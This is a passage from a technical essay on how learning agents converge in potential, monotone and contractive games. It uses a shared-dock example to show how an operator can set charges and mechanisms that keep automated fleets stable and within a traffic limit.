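Its curvature is −(3 + k) in the direction where both fleets increase together and 1 − k in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. The function is therefore strictly concave (curved downward in every direction) exactly when k exceeds 1, and it then has one peak, where each fleet sends 1/(3 + k). At k = 1 it depends only on total traffic, and every split of a total of ½ between the fleets is an equilibrium. The charge of x_i² that made the dock dominance-solvable corresponds to k = 2.

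If the potential is smooth and concave, every Nash equilibrium maximizes it. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain from a small change in its own action, so the potential is flat as each agent varies its action, or falls where a limit on actions lets the agent move only one way. For a smooth concave function, any such point is a maximum.

Abraham Neyman's *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) extends this to learners that keep changing their actions. A *correlated equilibrium* is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent could gain by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. If the strategy sets are compact and convex and the potential is smooth and strictly concave, there is only one correlated equilibrium, and it puts all its weight on the potential's maximum. Ui's *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (2008) obtains the same conclusion from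 a weaker condition that doesn't require a potential. When every agent's internal regret vanishes, the distribution of their joint actions over time approaches the set of correlated equilibria. With k above 1, fleets of such agents therefore send close to 1/(3 + k) in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Ordinary no-regret learners need not settle, as the 121-round schedule at the charged dock showed, and they can earn more by not settling. If k = 2 and the fleets alternate between (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), each earns an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. Neither has any regret, because no fixed action would have earned more than 0.074, and both do better than the 0.06 they would earn at equilibrium. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) studies this effect in symmetric two-player quadratic games with concave potentials, a class that includes the charged dock, and computes how much the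 players can gain.

A larger charge closes this gap. Suppose fleet i is d_i away from the equilibrium level in some round. Compared with always sending that level, the two fleets together lose

½(1 + k)(d1² + d2²) + 4·d1·d2

in the round. This is at least ½(k − 3)(d1² + d2²), so if k exceeds 3, every departure from equilibrium adds to the fleets' combined regret. No-regret fleets of any kind must then stay close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Below 3, small departures in opposite directions leave both fleets better off, and the guarantee fails.

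At k = 4, a round with total traffic above 1.2 adds at least 1.88 to the fleets' combined regret. If each fleet has a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, at most 106 of those rounds can have had traffic that high.

| k | Traffic per fleet in equilibrium | Total value W | Play concentrates there for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1/3 each | ½, ½ or 1/9 | no single equilibrium |
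| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | fleets with vanishing internal regret |
| 4 | 1/7 | 0.184 | every pair of no-regret fleets |

*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) characterises the games that have exactly one coarse correlated equilibrium. This matters when players hand their decisions to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel. An intermediary that cannot punish players for leaving can still coordinate them on any coarse correlated equilibrium, so it has nothing to offer them if there is only one. A charge with k above 3 would therefore also cover fleets that delegate to a common vendor that cannot punish them for leaving.

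### Agents that adapt too fast

A concave potential has one peak, but a learner that takes large steps can jump back and forth across it. Suppose each fleet repeatedly changes its traffic by η times the slope of its own payoff. Near the peak, an error shared by both fleets shrinks only if η is below 2/(3 + k), which is 0.4 at k = 2. With η = 1, fleets that start at (0, 0) both jump to 1, then drop back to 0, breaking the traffic limit every second round. Raising the charge to k = 4 lowers the threshold to about 0.29, because a stronger charge makes the slopes steeper. A charge that protects against every no-regret learner can therefore destabilize a fixed-step learner that was stable before.

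Even small differences between algorithms matter. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare two standard versions of multiplicative weights with learning rate ε. The *linear* version multiplies an action's probability by 1 − ε·C, where C is the action's cost, and the *exponential* version multiplies it by (1 − ε)^C. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. For small ε the two factors are nearly equal, and textbooks seldom distinguish the two versions. But at ε = 1 − e^(−10), an action with cost ½ keeps about half its weight under the linear version and less than 1% under the exponential one.

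The linear version converges in every congestion game as long as 1 − ε·C stays positive. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the expected potential then falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing, for any number of agents, each with its own constant learning rate. If the resting points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The proof shows that the update is a case of a procedure that Baum and Eagon had proved increases certain polynomials at every step.

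The exponential version can fail with two agents and two identical resources, where each agent's loss is half the number of agents using its resource. With the learning rate above, and both agents starting from the same probabilities, almost every start leads to a cycle of length two. Each agent's probability of picking the first resource alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855. The agents collide in 75% of rounds, compared with 50% in the mixed equilibrium. With unequal resources and a rate of 1 − e^(−40), Palaiopanos and colleagues find a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke proved that such a cycle implies cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly approach each other and separate without settling into a cycle.

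These failures require special circumstances. In the example with identical resources, each agent's cost is about 0.88 per round, when either fixed choice would have given 0.75, so agents with a no-regret guarantee could not continue the cycle. If the agents' starting probabilities differ at all, the update rule widens the gap every round until they use different resources. The cycle is therefore a danger mainly when the agents are identical copies, as they would be if two fleets installed the same vendor's software with the same default settings.

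Large populations cannot escape in this way, because the result already describes everyone's average behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues analyse a population of size N that divides between two identical routes with delay x^p, where x is the traffic on a route. The agents use multiplicative weights with an effective step size a, which is roughly ε·N^p. Near the even split, each round multiplies the error by 1 − a·p/2^p, so the split is stable if a is below 2^(p+1)/p. Above that, almost everyone eventually alternates between the routes in a cycle of length two. As a grows, average delay approaches 2^p times the optimum (16 times for p = 4), even though every equilibrium of such a game is within a factor of about p/ln p of the optimum. On two unequal routes, Piliouras and colleagues find chaos under projected gradient descent as well, so the problem isn't limited to multiplicative weights.

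How much this matters depends on how agents scale their delays. With p = 4 and 100 agents who react to raw delays, the learning rate ε must be below 8 × 10⁻⁸. A rate that declines as 1/√t would fall that low only after about 160 trillion rounds. Agents who first divide every delay by the largest possible delay are stable at ordinary learning rates. Piliouras and colleagues object that these agents must know N and p and hardly respond to absolute delays once the network is large.

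An operator usually can't set its neighbours' learning rates, but it may be able to limit how much each changes its traffic per round. Suppose the uncharged dock lets a fleet change by at most 0.05 per round, and each fleet always moves toward its current best response. A fleet increases its traffic only while x_i + 2·x_j is below 1, which means total traffic is also below 1. If only one fleet increases, the new total is at most 1.05. Both increase only when the total is below 2/3, so the new total is below 0.77. From any start with a total of at most 1.05, these fleets never reach the limit of 1.2, although no traffic level is forbidden. Starting from (0, 0), each climbs to 0.3 and then alternates between 0.3 and 0.35. A fleet that raises its traffic for some other reason can still cause an overload, but only gradually.

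Shrinking steps also help agents that don't yet know their payoffs. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, consider a shared information system, such as a navigation app, that estimates an unknown feature of the game from observed results and broadcasts its estimate. Each agent moves part of the way toward its best response under that estimate. Under standard conditions on how the steps shrink, beliefs and actions converge in potential games, but the actions don't always reach an equilibrium of the true game. At the dock, suppose everyone believes that delays reduce each fleet's payoff by 2·x1·x2, when the true figure is ½·x1·x2. If the fleets settle at (1, 0), they never delay each other, so they observe nothing that would correct the mistake. In this case the mistake keeps them within the limit, because fleets that knew the true figure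 would each send 2/3 and exceed it.

### How long improvement can take

Every improving move raises the potential, but agents may need a great many moves to settle. Consider n agents with two actions each who all receive the same payoff, which is then the potential. Their joint actions are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a move by one agent follows an edge. Some long paths along these edges never pass next to an earlier part of themselves. Let the payoff be zero off such a path and rise by 1 with each corner along it. At every corner before the last, exactly one agent can gain by moving, and its move leads to the next corner, so choosing the best move each time doesn't shorten the route. With 8 agents the path can have 98 moves. For larger numbers of agents it can include more than a quarter of all the corners, so 20 agents may need over 260,000 moves.

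Congestion games have the same weakness. In 2004, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium in a general congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The dock avoids this problem because its potential has a narrow range compared with the gains that matter to a fleet, which gives the bound of 150 moves. An operator can use the same calculation elsewhere. If neighbours ignore gains smaller than ε, one-at-a-time play stops after at most (highest Φ − lowest Φ)/ε moves. It stops at an approximate equilibrium, so the safety proof has to cover every outcome in which no neighbour can gain ε or more by moving alone. In the cube example, the potential's range is as large as the path is long, so the bound doesn't rule out a long path.

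### Noise that selects a peak

If a potential has several peaks, agents that sometimes make mistakes can find the highest one. In *log-linear learning*, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Blume proved that in a potential game, such agents spend most of their time at the highest peak in the long run if mistakes are rare enough. The long-run share of time at a joint action x is proportional to exp(β·Φ(x)), because a move from x to x′ is exp(β·[Φ(x′) − Φ(x)]) times as likely as the reverse move. With these shares, moves between any two joint actions are equally frequent in both directions.

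Suppose each fleet at the dock can send only 0 or 1, and the operator charges fleet 2 an extra 0.1 for sending 1, to give fleet 1 priority. The potential is then 0.5 at (1, 0), 0.4 at (0, 1), 0 at (0, 0) and −1.1 at (1, 1).

| β | Share of time at (1, 0) | Average rounds to leave (0, 1) for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | about 220 |
| 50 | 99.3% | about 2 billion |

The fleets can reach (1, 0) from (0, 1) only if one of them first makes a mistake, and the waiting time grows exponentially in β. The operator therefore has to choose between unreliable selection and selection that is too slow to matter. The noise does little damage to safety here, since at β = 10 both fleets send 1 in about one round in 12 million.

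The outcome with the highest potential may also be the wrong one. Suppose two fleets each earn 4 if both use a shared rail line, a fleet alone on the line earns 0, and a fleet that goes by road earns 3. Both do best on the rail line, but the potential is 2 higher when both use the road, because a fleet loses 3 by trying the line alone and only 1 by leaving it when its rival is there. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the ways independent learning fails to reach the best joint outcome, because noisy learners select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a game like this, that equilibrium is the better bet against a rival equally likely to do either.

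The operator can correct the selection by paying each fleet for its marginal contribution. A fleet that joins its rival on the rail line benefits the rival by 4, so the operator pays it 4. The potential then equals total value, which is highest when both fleets use the line. To recover the money, the operator can charge each fleet 4 whenever its rival uses the line. A fleet can't control that charge, so its incentives stay the same. When both fleets use the line, the payments and charges cancel.

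## Monotone games

The dock has a potential because the fleets delay each other equally. Many neighbours affect each other unequally, and some want opposite things, as when one fleet tries to travel at the same hours as a rival that is trying to avoid it. *Monotone games* don't need this symmetry. Their payoffs jointly keep any two courses of play from moving further apart. If the payoffs also pull the two courses together strongly enough, the game has one equilibrium, which simple learning rules can reach.

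### The condition and a test for it

Let v(x) list every agent's payoff slope at the joint action x, each taken with respect to that agent's own action. A game is monotone if

(v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0

for every two joint actions x and x′, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It is *strictly monotone* if the left side is below zero whenever x′ differs from x, and *strongly monotone* if the left side is at most −μ‖x′ − x‖² for some fixed μ above zero. For a single agent, these conditions amount to ordinary concavity of its payoff and two stricter forms of it.

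The idea goes back to Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). His condition, *diagonal strict concavity*, requires the strict inequality to hold after each agent's slope is multiplied by a positive weight that the analyst chooses. If each agent's actions form a closed, bounded, convex set and its payoff is concave in its own action, the condition guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

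Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, gives a short proof that a strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. At x no agent gains by moving slightly toward its part of y, so v(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0. At y no agent gains by moving slightly toward its part of x, so v(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (v(y) − v(x))·(y − x) ≥ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless x = y.

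In practice, one can test for monotonicity using the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each agent's slope changes with each agent's action. The game is strictly monotone if the symmetric part of J, ½(J + Jᵀ), is negative definite (all its eigenvalues are below zero) at every joint action. It is strongly monotone if the eigenvalues never exceed −μ for some μ > 0. At the dock with a charge of ½k·x_i², the symmetric part is negative definite when k exceeds 1. The potential is strictly concave under the same condition, because in a game with an exact potential, J is the potential's matrix of second derivatives.

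A game that fails the unweighted test may still pass with Rosen's weights. If delays cost 2·x1·x2 for fleet 1 but only ¼·x1·x2 for fleet 2, the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of +1/8, so the game fails the unweighted test. With a weight of 8 on fleet 2, both eigenvalues are negative, so this dock has a single equilibrium, at (0, 1), even without charges.

### One equilibrium, no potential

Suppose each fleet chooses how far to shift its departures from noon, between an hour earlier (−1) and an hour later (1). Fleet 1 wants to shift away from fleet 2, and fleet 2 wants to follow. Their payoffs are

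−½x1² − 2·x1·x2 and −½x2² + 2·x1·x2.

The slopes are −x1 − 2·x2 and −x2 + 2·x1. The cross terms cancel in the monotonicity condition, leaving −‖x′ − x‖². The game is therefore strongly monotone with μ = 1, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0).

The game has no exact potential, since the rate at which one fleet's shift changes the other's slope is −2 for one fleet and +2 for the other. It has no ordinal potential either, because profitable moves can form a cycle. From (1, 1), fleet 1 gains 4 by moving to −1, fleet 2 then gains 4 by also moving to −1, and two more such moves return them to (1, 1).

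Taking turns ended the alternation at the dock, but it doesn't help here. Whether the fleets move in turn or together, their best responses cycle through the same four corners: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The average joint action over the cycle is (0, 0), which is the equilibrium. A guarantee that average play approaches the equilibrium would therefore hold even though every round is as far from it as the rules allow.

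Gradient learners do better, because if each fleet shifts continuously in the direction that raises its payoff, the distance to equilibrium shrinks as e^(−t). Rosen proved that a process of this kind is globally stable in every strictly concave game. The rule is uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense, so these games are another family in which their impossibility theorem does not rule out convergence.

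Real software moves in steps. If each fleet changes its shift by η times its slope, then near the equilibrium each round multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − η)² + (2η)² = 1 − 2η + 5η²,

which is below 1 only if η is below 0.4. At η = 0.2, fleets that start at distance 1 come within 0.01 in 42 rounds. At 0.4 they circle at a constant distance, and above that they spiral out toward the edges. A step of size 1 is exactly the best response, which explains the corners, and it also shows that a strongly monotone game need not have best responses that contract.

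*Learning with Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) gives the general rule. If the slopes change at most L times as fast as the joint action, gradient steps converge geometrically for η below 2μ/L². Here L is √5 and the rule gives 0.4. But the rule's limit can be far lower than necessary. For the dock with k = 2, it gives 0.08, while the true threshold is again 0.4.

The fleets at that dock could alternate between (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3) without regret, but strong monotonicity stops them from doing so indefinitely if they use online gradient ascent. The usual guarantee for that method limits *linearised regret*, a stricter quantity that replaces each round's payoff by its slope at the action played. Every round away from equilibrium adds at least μ times the squared distance to the fleets' combined linearised regret. At k = 2, an overload adds at least 1.6, so if each fleet's linearised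 regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, at most 125 of those rounds broke the limit. A charge with k above 1 is enough for fleets known to use gradient methods, whereas covering every kind of no-regret fleet took k above 3.

### How fast play itself converges

A *last-iterate* guarantee applies to the joint action in round t, not the average up to round t. In merely monotone games, plain gradient steps may not provide this guarantee. If we remove the two −½x_i² terms from the departure game and reduce the coefficient 2 to 1, each step of size η multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 + η², so play moves away from equilibrium at every step size.

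One remedy is *extragradient*, which takes a trial step, reads the slopes there, and uses them for the real step from the original position. In the same game, the factor becomes 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for η below 1. Extragradient needs two readings in every round. *Optimistic gradient* needs only one, because it uses the previous round's slopes to predict the next round's. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis prove in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that optimistic gradient converges in smooth monotone games. They measure convergence by the *gap*, an upper bound on the total the agents could gain if each deviated alone.

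When readings are noisy, the agent's update needs an extra term. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) analyses an *anchored* method, in which every step also pulls the agent back toward its starting point, with a weight that fades roughly as 1/t. The method uses one noisy reading per round and works without knowing how long the game will last. Two other results from 2026 had reached the same convergence rate only by fixing the number of rounds in advance.

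Between monotone and strongly monotone games lies a class that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-time last-iterate convergence for multi-agent learning in games*, introduced to this field. A game is *co-coercive* if, for some λ above zero,

(v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) ≤ −λ‖v(x′) − v(x)‖².

The pull may vanish, but only between joint actions with the same slopes. This happens in the dock with k = 1, whose many equilibria all have the same total traffic. A proof that limits only the total therefore holds whichever equilibrium the fleets reach. With exact readings, play converges for fixed steps below 2λ, which gives the correct threshold of 0.4 for both the departure game and the dock with k = 2.

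*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) proves that plain gradient steps reach the set of equilibria with probability one even when the noise never fades, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem assumes that actions have no upper or lower limits, so it doesn't strictly cover the dock.

| Game | Slopes observed | Method | What shrinks, and how fast | Source |
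|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | exact | plain steps of fixed size | distance, geometrically | Sakos |
| Strongly monotone | noisy | plain, shrinking steps | mean squared distance, 1/t | earlier work cited by Chandak and colleagues |
| Co-coercive | noisy | plain, shrinking steps | mean squared slope, log(t)/t^(1/3) | Chandak and colleagues |
| Monotone | exact | optimistic gradient | gap, 1/t^(1/2) | Golowich and colleagues |
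| Monotone | noisy | anchored steps | expected gap, 1/t^(1/4) | Kim and Alacaoglu |

Cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds at the rate 1/t^(1/2), and 10,000 times as many at 1/t^(1/4). An owner who cares about its own payoff may also have little reason to install the anchored method for the operator's benefit, because Kim and Alacaoglu can bound the method's regret only by order T^(3/4), compared with √T for standard algorithms.

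### Agents that see only their own payoffs

A fleet may know what it earned today without knowing the slope of its payoff. It can estimate the slope by varying its action at random and observing what it earns. For a class of games that includes strongly monotone ones, *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium* (2023) obtains a convergence rate of 1/t^(1/2) with one payoff reading per round, which matches the best known bound, and 1/t with two. The second reading is hard to get at a real dock, because the fleet would need to know what another action would have earned against the same traffic.

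Shared constraints slow convergence further. The dock's total of 1.2 could be a joint constraint on the fleets, a case Rosen already allowed. When such constraints are linear, *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) proves rates close to 1/t^(1/4) with one reading and 1/t^(1/2) with two.

Convergence rates for two-player zero-sum games have improved quickly. According to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), the first high-probability result, in 2023, was T^(−1/8). *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reached about T^(−1/5), and the 2026 paper reaches about T^(−1/4) for general convex action sets.

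*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) cites proofs that when players see only payoffs, the actual path of play can't converge faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation or t^(−1/4) with high probability, although averages converge at t^(−1/2). It then shows that the path itself can converge at t^(−1/2) if players also see their opponent's actions. An operator who publishes each fleet's traffic after every round may therefore speed up learning without changing any payoffs.

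### Delays and mixed software

Late information shrinks the range of safe step sizes. If the fleets in the departure game react to slopes that are one round old, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. Putting more weight on the prediction can compensate. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) simulates a weighted rock-paper-scissors game with feedback four rounds late. Play converges when the weight is 5 or 6 and moves away from equilibrium when it is 3 or 4. The weight has to exceed the delay, so software tuned for a booking system with prompt feedback could fail on one with slow feedback.

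Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, drop the requirement that agents know the delay. When both players in a smooth zero-sum game use their algorithm, each player's regret is at most a constant plus a multiple of the largest number of rounds awaiting feedback at once, however long the game runs. But their convergence guarantee is for average play, and the four corners example showed that this is not enough for a safety proof.

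Neighbours will also run different software. *Asymmetric Feedback Learning in Online Convex Games* (2023) studies games in which some agents observe slopes and others only payoffs, and uses strong monotonicity to analyse convergence. Differences in speed can even help convergence. If the two fleets in the departure game use steps η1 and η2, with η1 + η2 below 2, play converges near the equilibrium when 1/η1 + 1/η2 exceeds 5. This condition holds when one fleet plays its best response every round (a step of 1) and the other takes gradient steps below 0.25, but play cycles if both fleets play best responses.

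### Noise that never fades

The convergence results for noisy slopes all rely on shrinking steps, but developers often keep step sizes fixed because shrinking them makes learning slow. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, ask what follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms then do in the long run. In a strongly monotone game play gets near the equilibrium in finite expected time, but it doesn't stay there for good. It can wander off infinitely often, and it always comes back. If the equilibrium is away from the boundary, the long-run share of rounds within a distance r of it is at least

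1 − r_σ²/r²,

for balls that also stay clear of the boundary. The radius r_σ grows with the noise and with the square root of the step size.

A similar calculation for the dock shows how much this protects the proof. Suppose k = 2, the fleets take gradient steps of 0.1, and the noise in their two slopes has a total variance of 0.25. The long-run mean squared distance from (0.2, 0.2) is then at most 0.013. An overload requires a squared distance of at least 0.32, so overloads occur in at most about 4% of rounds in the long run. Steps of 0.01 lower this bound to 0.4%, but the fleets then take about ten times as long to approach equilibrium.

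A hard limit on the noise gives a much better result. If the noise, a two-entry vector, never exceeds 0.5 in length, the fleets' distance from equilibrium after each round is at most 0.9 times their previous distance plus 0.05. Fleets that start at (0, 0) therefore always stay within 0.5 of equilibrium. The nearest overload is 0.57 from equilibrium, so the assumption holds in every round even though the fleets never converge.

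Without strong monotonicity, noise can keep learners from settling. Lotidis and colleagues call a game *null-monotone* if the monotonicity condition always holds with equality, as in the departure game without its −½x_i² terms. In these games, exact continuous-time learners circle the equilibrium, but with noise they drift outward, and the expected time for them to get closer to the equilibrium than they started is infinite. If actions are bounded, play tends toward the extremes.

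Most merely monotone games lie between these two cases. For these games, Lotidis and colleagues only suggest that play should wander in the directions without a pull and move toward equilibrium in the others. Whether the wandering endangers a proof depends on which directions lack the pull. At the dock with k = 1, noise moves the split between the fleets at random, but their slopes still push total traffic back toward ½ as long as neither fleet is at a limit.

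### Adding the pull with a charge

An operator can make a game strongly monotone by adding a convex charge. Charging each agent ½k·x_i² lowers every eigenvalue of the symmetric part by k. If m is the largest eigenvalue at any point before the charge, any k above m makes the game strongly monotone, with μ = k − m. Sakos applies this to rock-paper-scissors by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of each player's mixed strategy from that player's payoff.

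The learners then converge to the equilibrium of the charged game, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* points out. At the dock, the symmetric equilibrium moves from 1/3 to 1/(3 + k), and the charge reduces the dock's value. If actions lie between 0 and 1, no agent at the new equilibrium could gain more than k/2, not counting charges, by changing its action alone. A small charge therefore distorts a merely monotone game only slightly, but it pulls the learners only weakly toward equilibrium, so they learn slowly.

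The operator can avoid this shift by charging ½k(x_i − c_i)², which has the same effect on the eigenvalues but is zero at the target c. If c is already an equilibrium, it remains one. At the dock with c = (1, 0) and k above 1, fleet 1 pays for sending less than 1, fleet 2 pays for sending anything, and (1, 0) becomes the only equilibrium. This resembles the promises that cost nothing when everyone complies, except that the operator needs the authority to charge. The operator also has to know an equilibrium in advance.

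When the game is already strongly monotone and the fleets only overreact, the operator can instead charge each fleet ½k times the square of its change since the last round. In the departure game, a fleet that considers only the current round then moves 1/(1 + k) of the way to what would be its best response without the charge, which is a gradient step of that size. With k above 1.5, the step is below 0.4, and fleets that would have cycled through the corners converge near the equilibrium. The charge fades as the fleets settle and doesn't move the equilibrium, so the operator doesn't need to know where the equilibrium is.

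## Contractive games

In the departure game, gradient learners taking small steps reached the equilibrium, but fleets that played full best responses cycled through the corners forever. An operator whose neighbours react that strongly needs a condition on their best responses. In a *contractive game*, best responding brings any two joint actions closer by at least a fixed factor.

### The fixed-point argument

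Let β(x) be the joint action in which every agent best-responds to x. The game is contractive if there is a way of measuring distance, d, and a number ξ below 1 such that

d(β(x), β(x′)) ≤ ξ·d(x, x′)

for every two joint actions x and x′. The simplest distance is the largest difference in any one agent's action. For that distance, Healy and Mathevet use a quick test. Take the slopes of an agent's best response with respect to each other agent's action, ignore their signs, and add them up. If the sum stays below some ξ < 1 for every agent at every joint action, the game is contractive.

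At the dock with a charge of ½k·x_i², the slope of a fleet's best response is at most 2/(1 + k) in absolute value, so the game is contractive for k above 1. At k = 2, ξ is 2/3.

When all agents best-respond together in a contractive game, each joint move is at most ξ times as long as the one before. The remaining moves therefore add up to at most ξ/(1 − ξ) times the length of the latest one, so play converges to a single point. That point is a best response to itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium. There can't be a second equilibrium, because best responding would leave both in place, while contraction requires the distance between them to shrink.

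This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also lets the operator bound the remaining error without knowing where the equilibrium is. At k = 2, best-responding fleets are never farther from equilibrium than twice the length of their last move.

### Learners the theorem covers

Few neighbours respond only to the last round. Healy and Mathevet prove that play also converges under a wider family of learning rules, which they call *adaptive best-response dynamics*. Under these rules, early play must eventually stop affecting agents' choices. The limit on what agents may play depends on the smallest ball around the equilibrium that contains all reasonably recent play. They may play anything no farther from the equilibrium than the farthest best response to any point in that ball. Because the game is contractive, their distance from the equilibrium is then at most ξ times the ball's radius. Once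 the older rounds no longer count as recent, the same argument applies to the smaller ball.

The family includes agents that best-respond to the last round, to the average of the last several rounds (a rule that fits laboratory subjects fairly well), or to any other weighted average of recent rounds. If we measure distance by the largest single difference, the agents don't need to share a rule. One fleet can respond to yesterday's traffic and the other to last week's average. They can also move at the same time, take turns, or work from old reports.

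Fictitious play, in which an agent best-responds to the whole distribution of its rivals' past actions, needs an extra condition to be sure of settling. Healy and Mathevet show why with a game in which two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1. Each earns its highest payoff, 1, by choosing half the other's number, so the game is contractive. But choosing 1 earns almost as much, whatever the other does. An agent that is unsure which of several numbers its rival will choose therefore does best by playing 1, and play may never reach the equilibrium at (0, 0). This can't happen if each agent's payoff is concave in its own action, as it is at the dock.

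Contraction does not guarantee that every no-regret learner settles. For example, the dock at k = 2 is contractive, but no-regret fleets can still alternate there. The theorem also excludes agents that keep experimenting at random.

### Why supermodularity is not enough

Earlier designers of stable mechanisms aimed for *supermodular games*, which have strategic complementarities and a closed, bounded range of actions for each agent. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that adaptive learners in such a game end up between its lowest and highest equilibria. In 2002, Yan Chen used this idea to design a family of mechanisms for funding public goods.

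Healy and Mathevet illustrate their warning about corner equilibria with a game in which two agents each choose a number between −100 and 100, and each agent's best response is α times the other's number. The game is supermodular for any positive α. At α = 0.5 it is also contractive, and play converges to (0, 0). At α = 2 there are equilibria at (−100, −100), (0, 0) and (100, 100), so the theorem does not rule out any outcome, and best responders who start near (0, 0) move away from it.

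Removing the limits on the numbers makes the problem worse. The corner equilibria disappear and only (0, 0) is left, but play now moves further and further from it. Most mechanisms in this literature allow unlimited messages. Healy and Mathevet construct one with the right equilibrium outcomes and upward-sloping best responses, and simulate four agents who start within ¼ of the equilibrium. The errors triple every period, and by the eighth period the messages are larger than 500.

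Convergence depends on how steep the best responses are, whether they slope up or down. In many public-goods mechanisms, the designer can raise the slope by increasing a penalty for disagreement. With no penalty, the slope is about −(n − 1) for n agents, and with a very large one it approaches +1. As the penalty increases, the game becomes contractive before it becomes supermodular. In one five-agent example, contraction requires a penalty of 30 and supermodularity a penalty of 80. Van Essen later showed that Chen's mechanisms are also contractive, so they are stable, although the original argument did not establish this.

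### Mechanisms with one number and with two

Healy and Mathevet then look for contractive mechanisms that also produce efficient outcomes. Suppose n fleets share the cost of keeping the dock open, κ per hour, and every hour benefits them all. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, each fleet has its own price per hour, the prices add up to κ, and at those prices all the fleets want the same number of hours. For goods that people consume separately, the counterpart is the *Walrasian equilibrium* of an ordinary market, where everybody faces the same price. The mechanism's Nash equilibria must lead to exactly these outcomes, whatever the fleets' preferences.

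If each fleet reports a single number and preferences can vary widely, the mechanism must offer each fleet a price that depends only on what the others report. Otherwise, for some preferences, a fleet would be content with an outcome that isn't a Lindahl equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet prove that no such mechanism is contractive.

If the opening time is the sum of the reports, then when fleet 2 asks for an extra hour, fleet 1 wants to ask for one hour less to restore the total it preferred. This reaction has a slope of −1, which is already too steep for a contraction. The mechanism could weaken the reaction by lowering fleet 1's price when fleet 2 asks for more. But the prices must still add up to κ, so another fleet's price would rise, and that fleet would cut its request by more than an hour.

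A second number solves the problem. Arrange the fleets in a circle. Fleet i reports the hours it wants, r_i, and a guess s_i, which should equal γ times the next fleet's request. The dock stays open for the average of the requests, and fleet i's price per hour is

κ/n + δ·[(n − 1)·s_{i−1} − γ·Σ_{j≠i} r_j].

Fleet i also pays a penalty of ½(s_i − γ·r_{i+1})² for its own wrong guess and ½δ(s_{i−1} − γ·r_i)² for its neighbour's wrong guess about it. In equilibrium all the guesses are right, the penalties are zero and the prices add up to κ. While the fleets are still learning, the prices don't have to add up to κ, so the mechanism can weaken every fleet's reaction at the same time.

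The operator has to choose γ and δ to suit the fleets' preferences. Suppose there are three fleets, and the value each puts on one more hour falls by between ½ and 2 with every hour already provided. With γ = 2/3 and δ = 1.1, best responding reduces the largest error by at least 30% per round.

In this version, payments may not match costs until the fleets settle. For five or more fleets, Healy and Mathevet correct this by adding to each fleet's bill an amount that depends only on the other fleets' messages. The budget then balances in every round, and the best responses stay the same. They also give a two-number mechanism for Walrasian outcomes, which they balance in the same way.

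### Limits on preferences

These mechanisms require *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that an agent's payoff is its money plus a separate value for the good. This kind of restriction is hard to avoid, because Jordan proved in 1986 that for any well-behaved mechanism that implements Walrasian outcomes, there is an economy whose only market equilibrium is unstable under a wide class of continuous-time learning rules. Kim extended the result to public goods in 1987.

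Each agent's marginal value for the good must also fall by at least a known minimum amount with each unit. If it falls by only 0.01 per unit, a price increase of 0.1 makes the agent want ten fewer units. Healy and Mathevet prove that no mechanism implementing these outcomes can be contractive if the rate of decline may be arbitrarily close to zero. An operator therefore needs bounds on the fleets' preferences before it can set γ and δ. With several goods, the operator can run the mechanism separately for each one if the value of one good doesn't depend on how much of another an agent has.

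### Agents who hear only their neighbours

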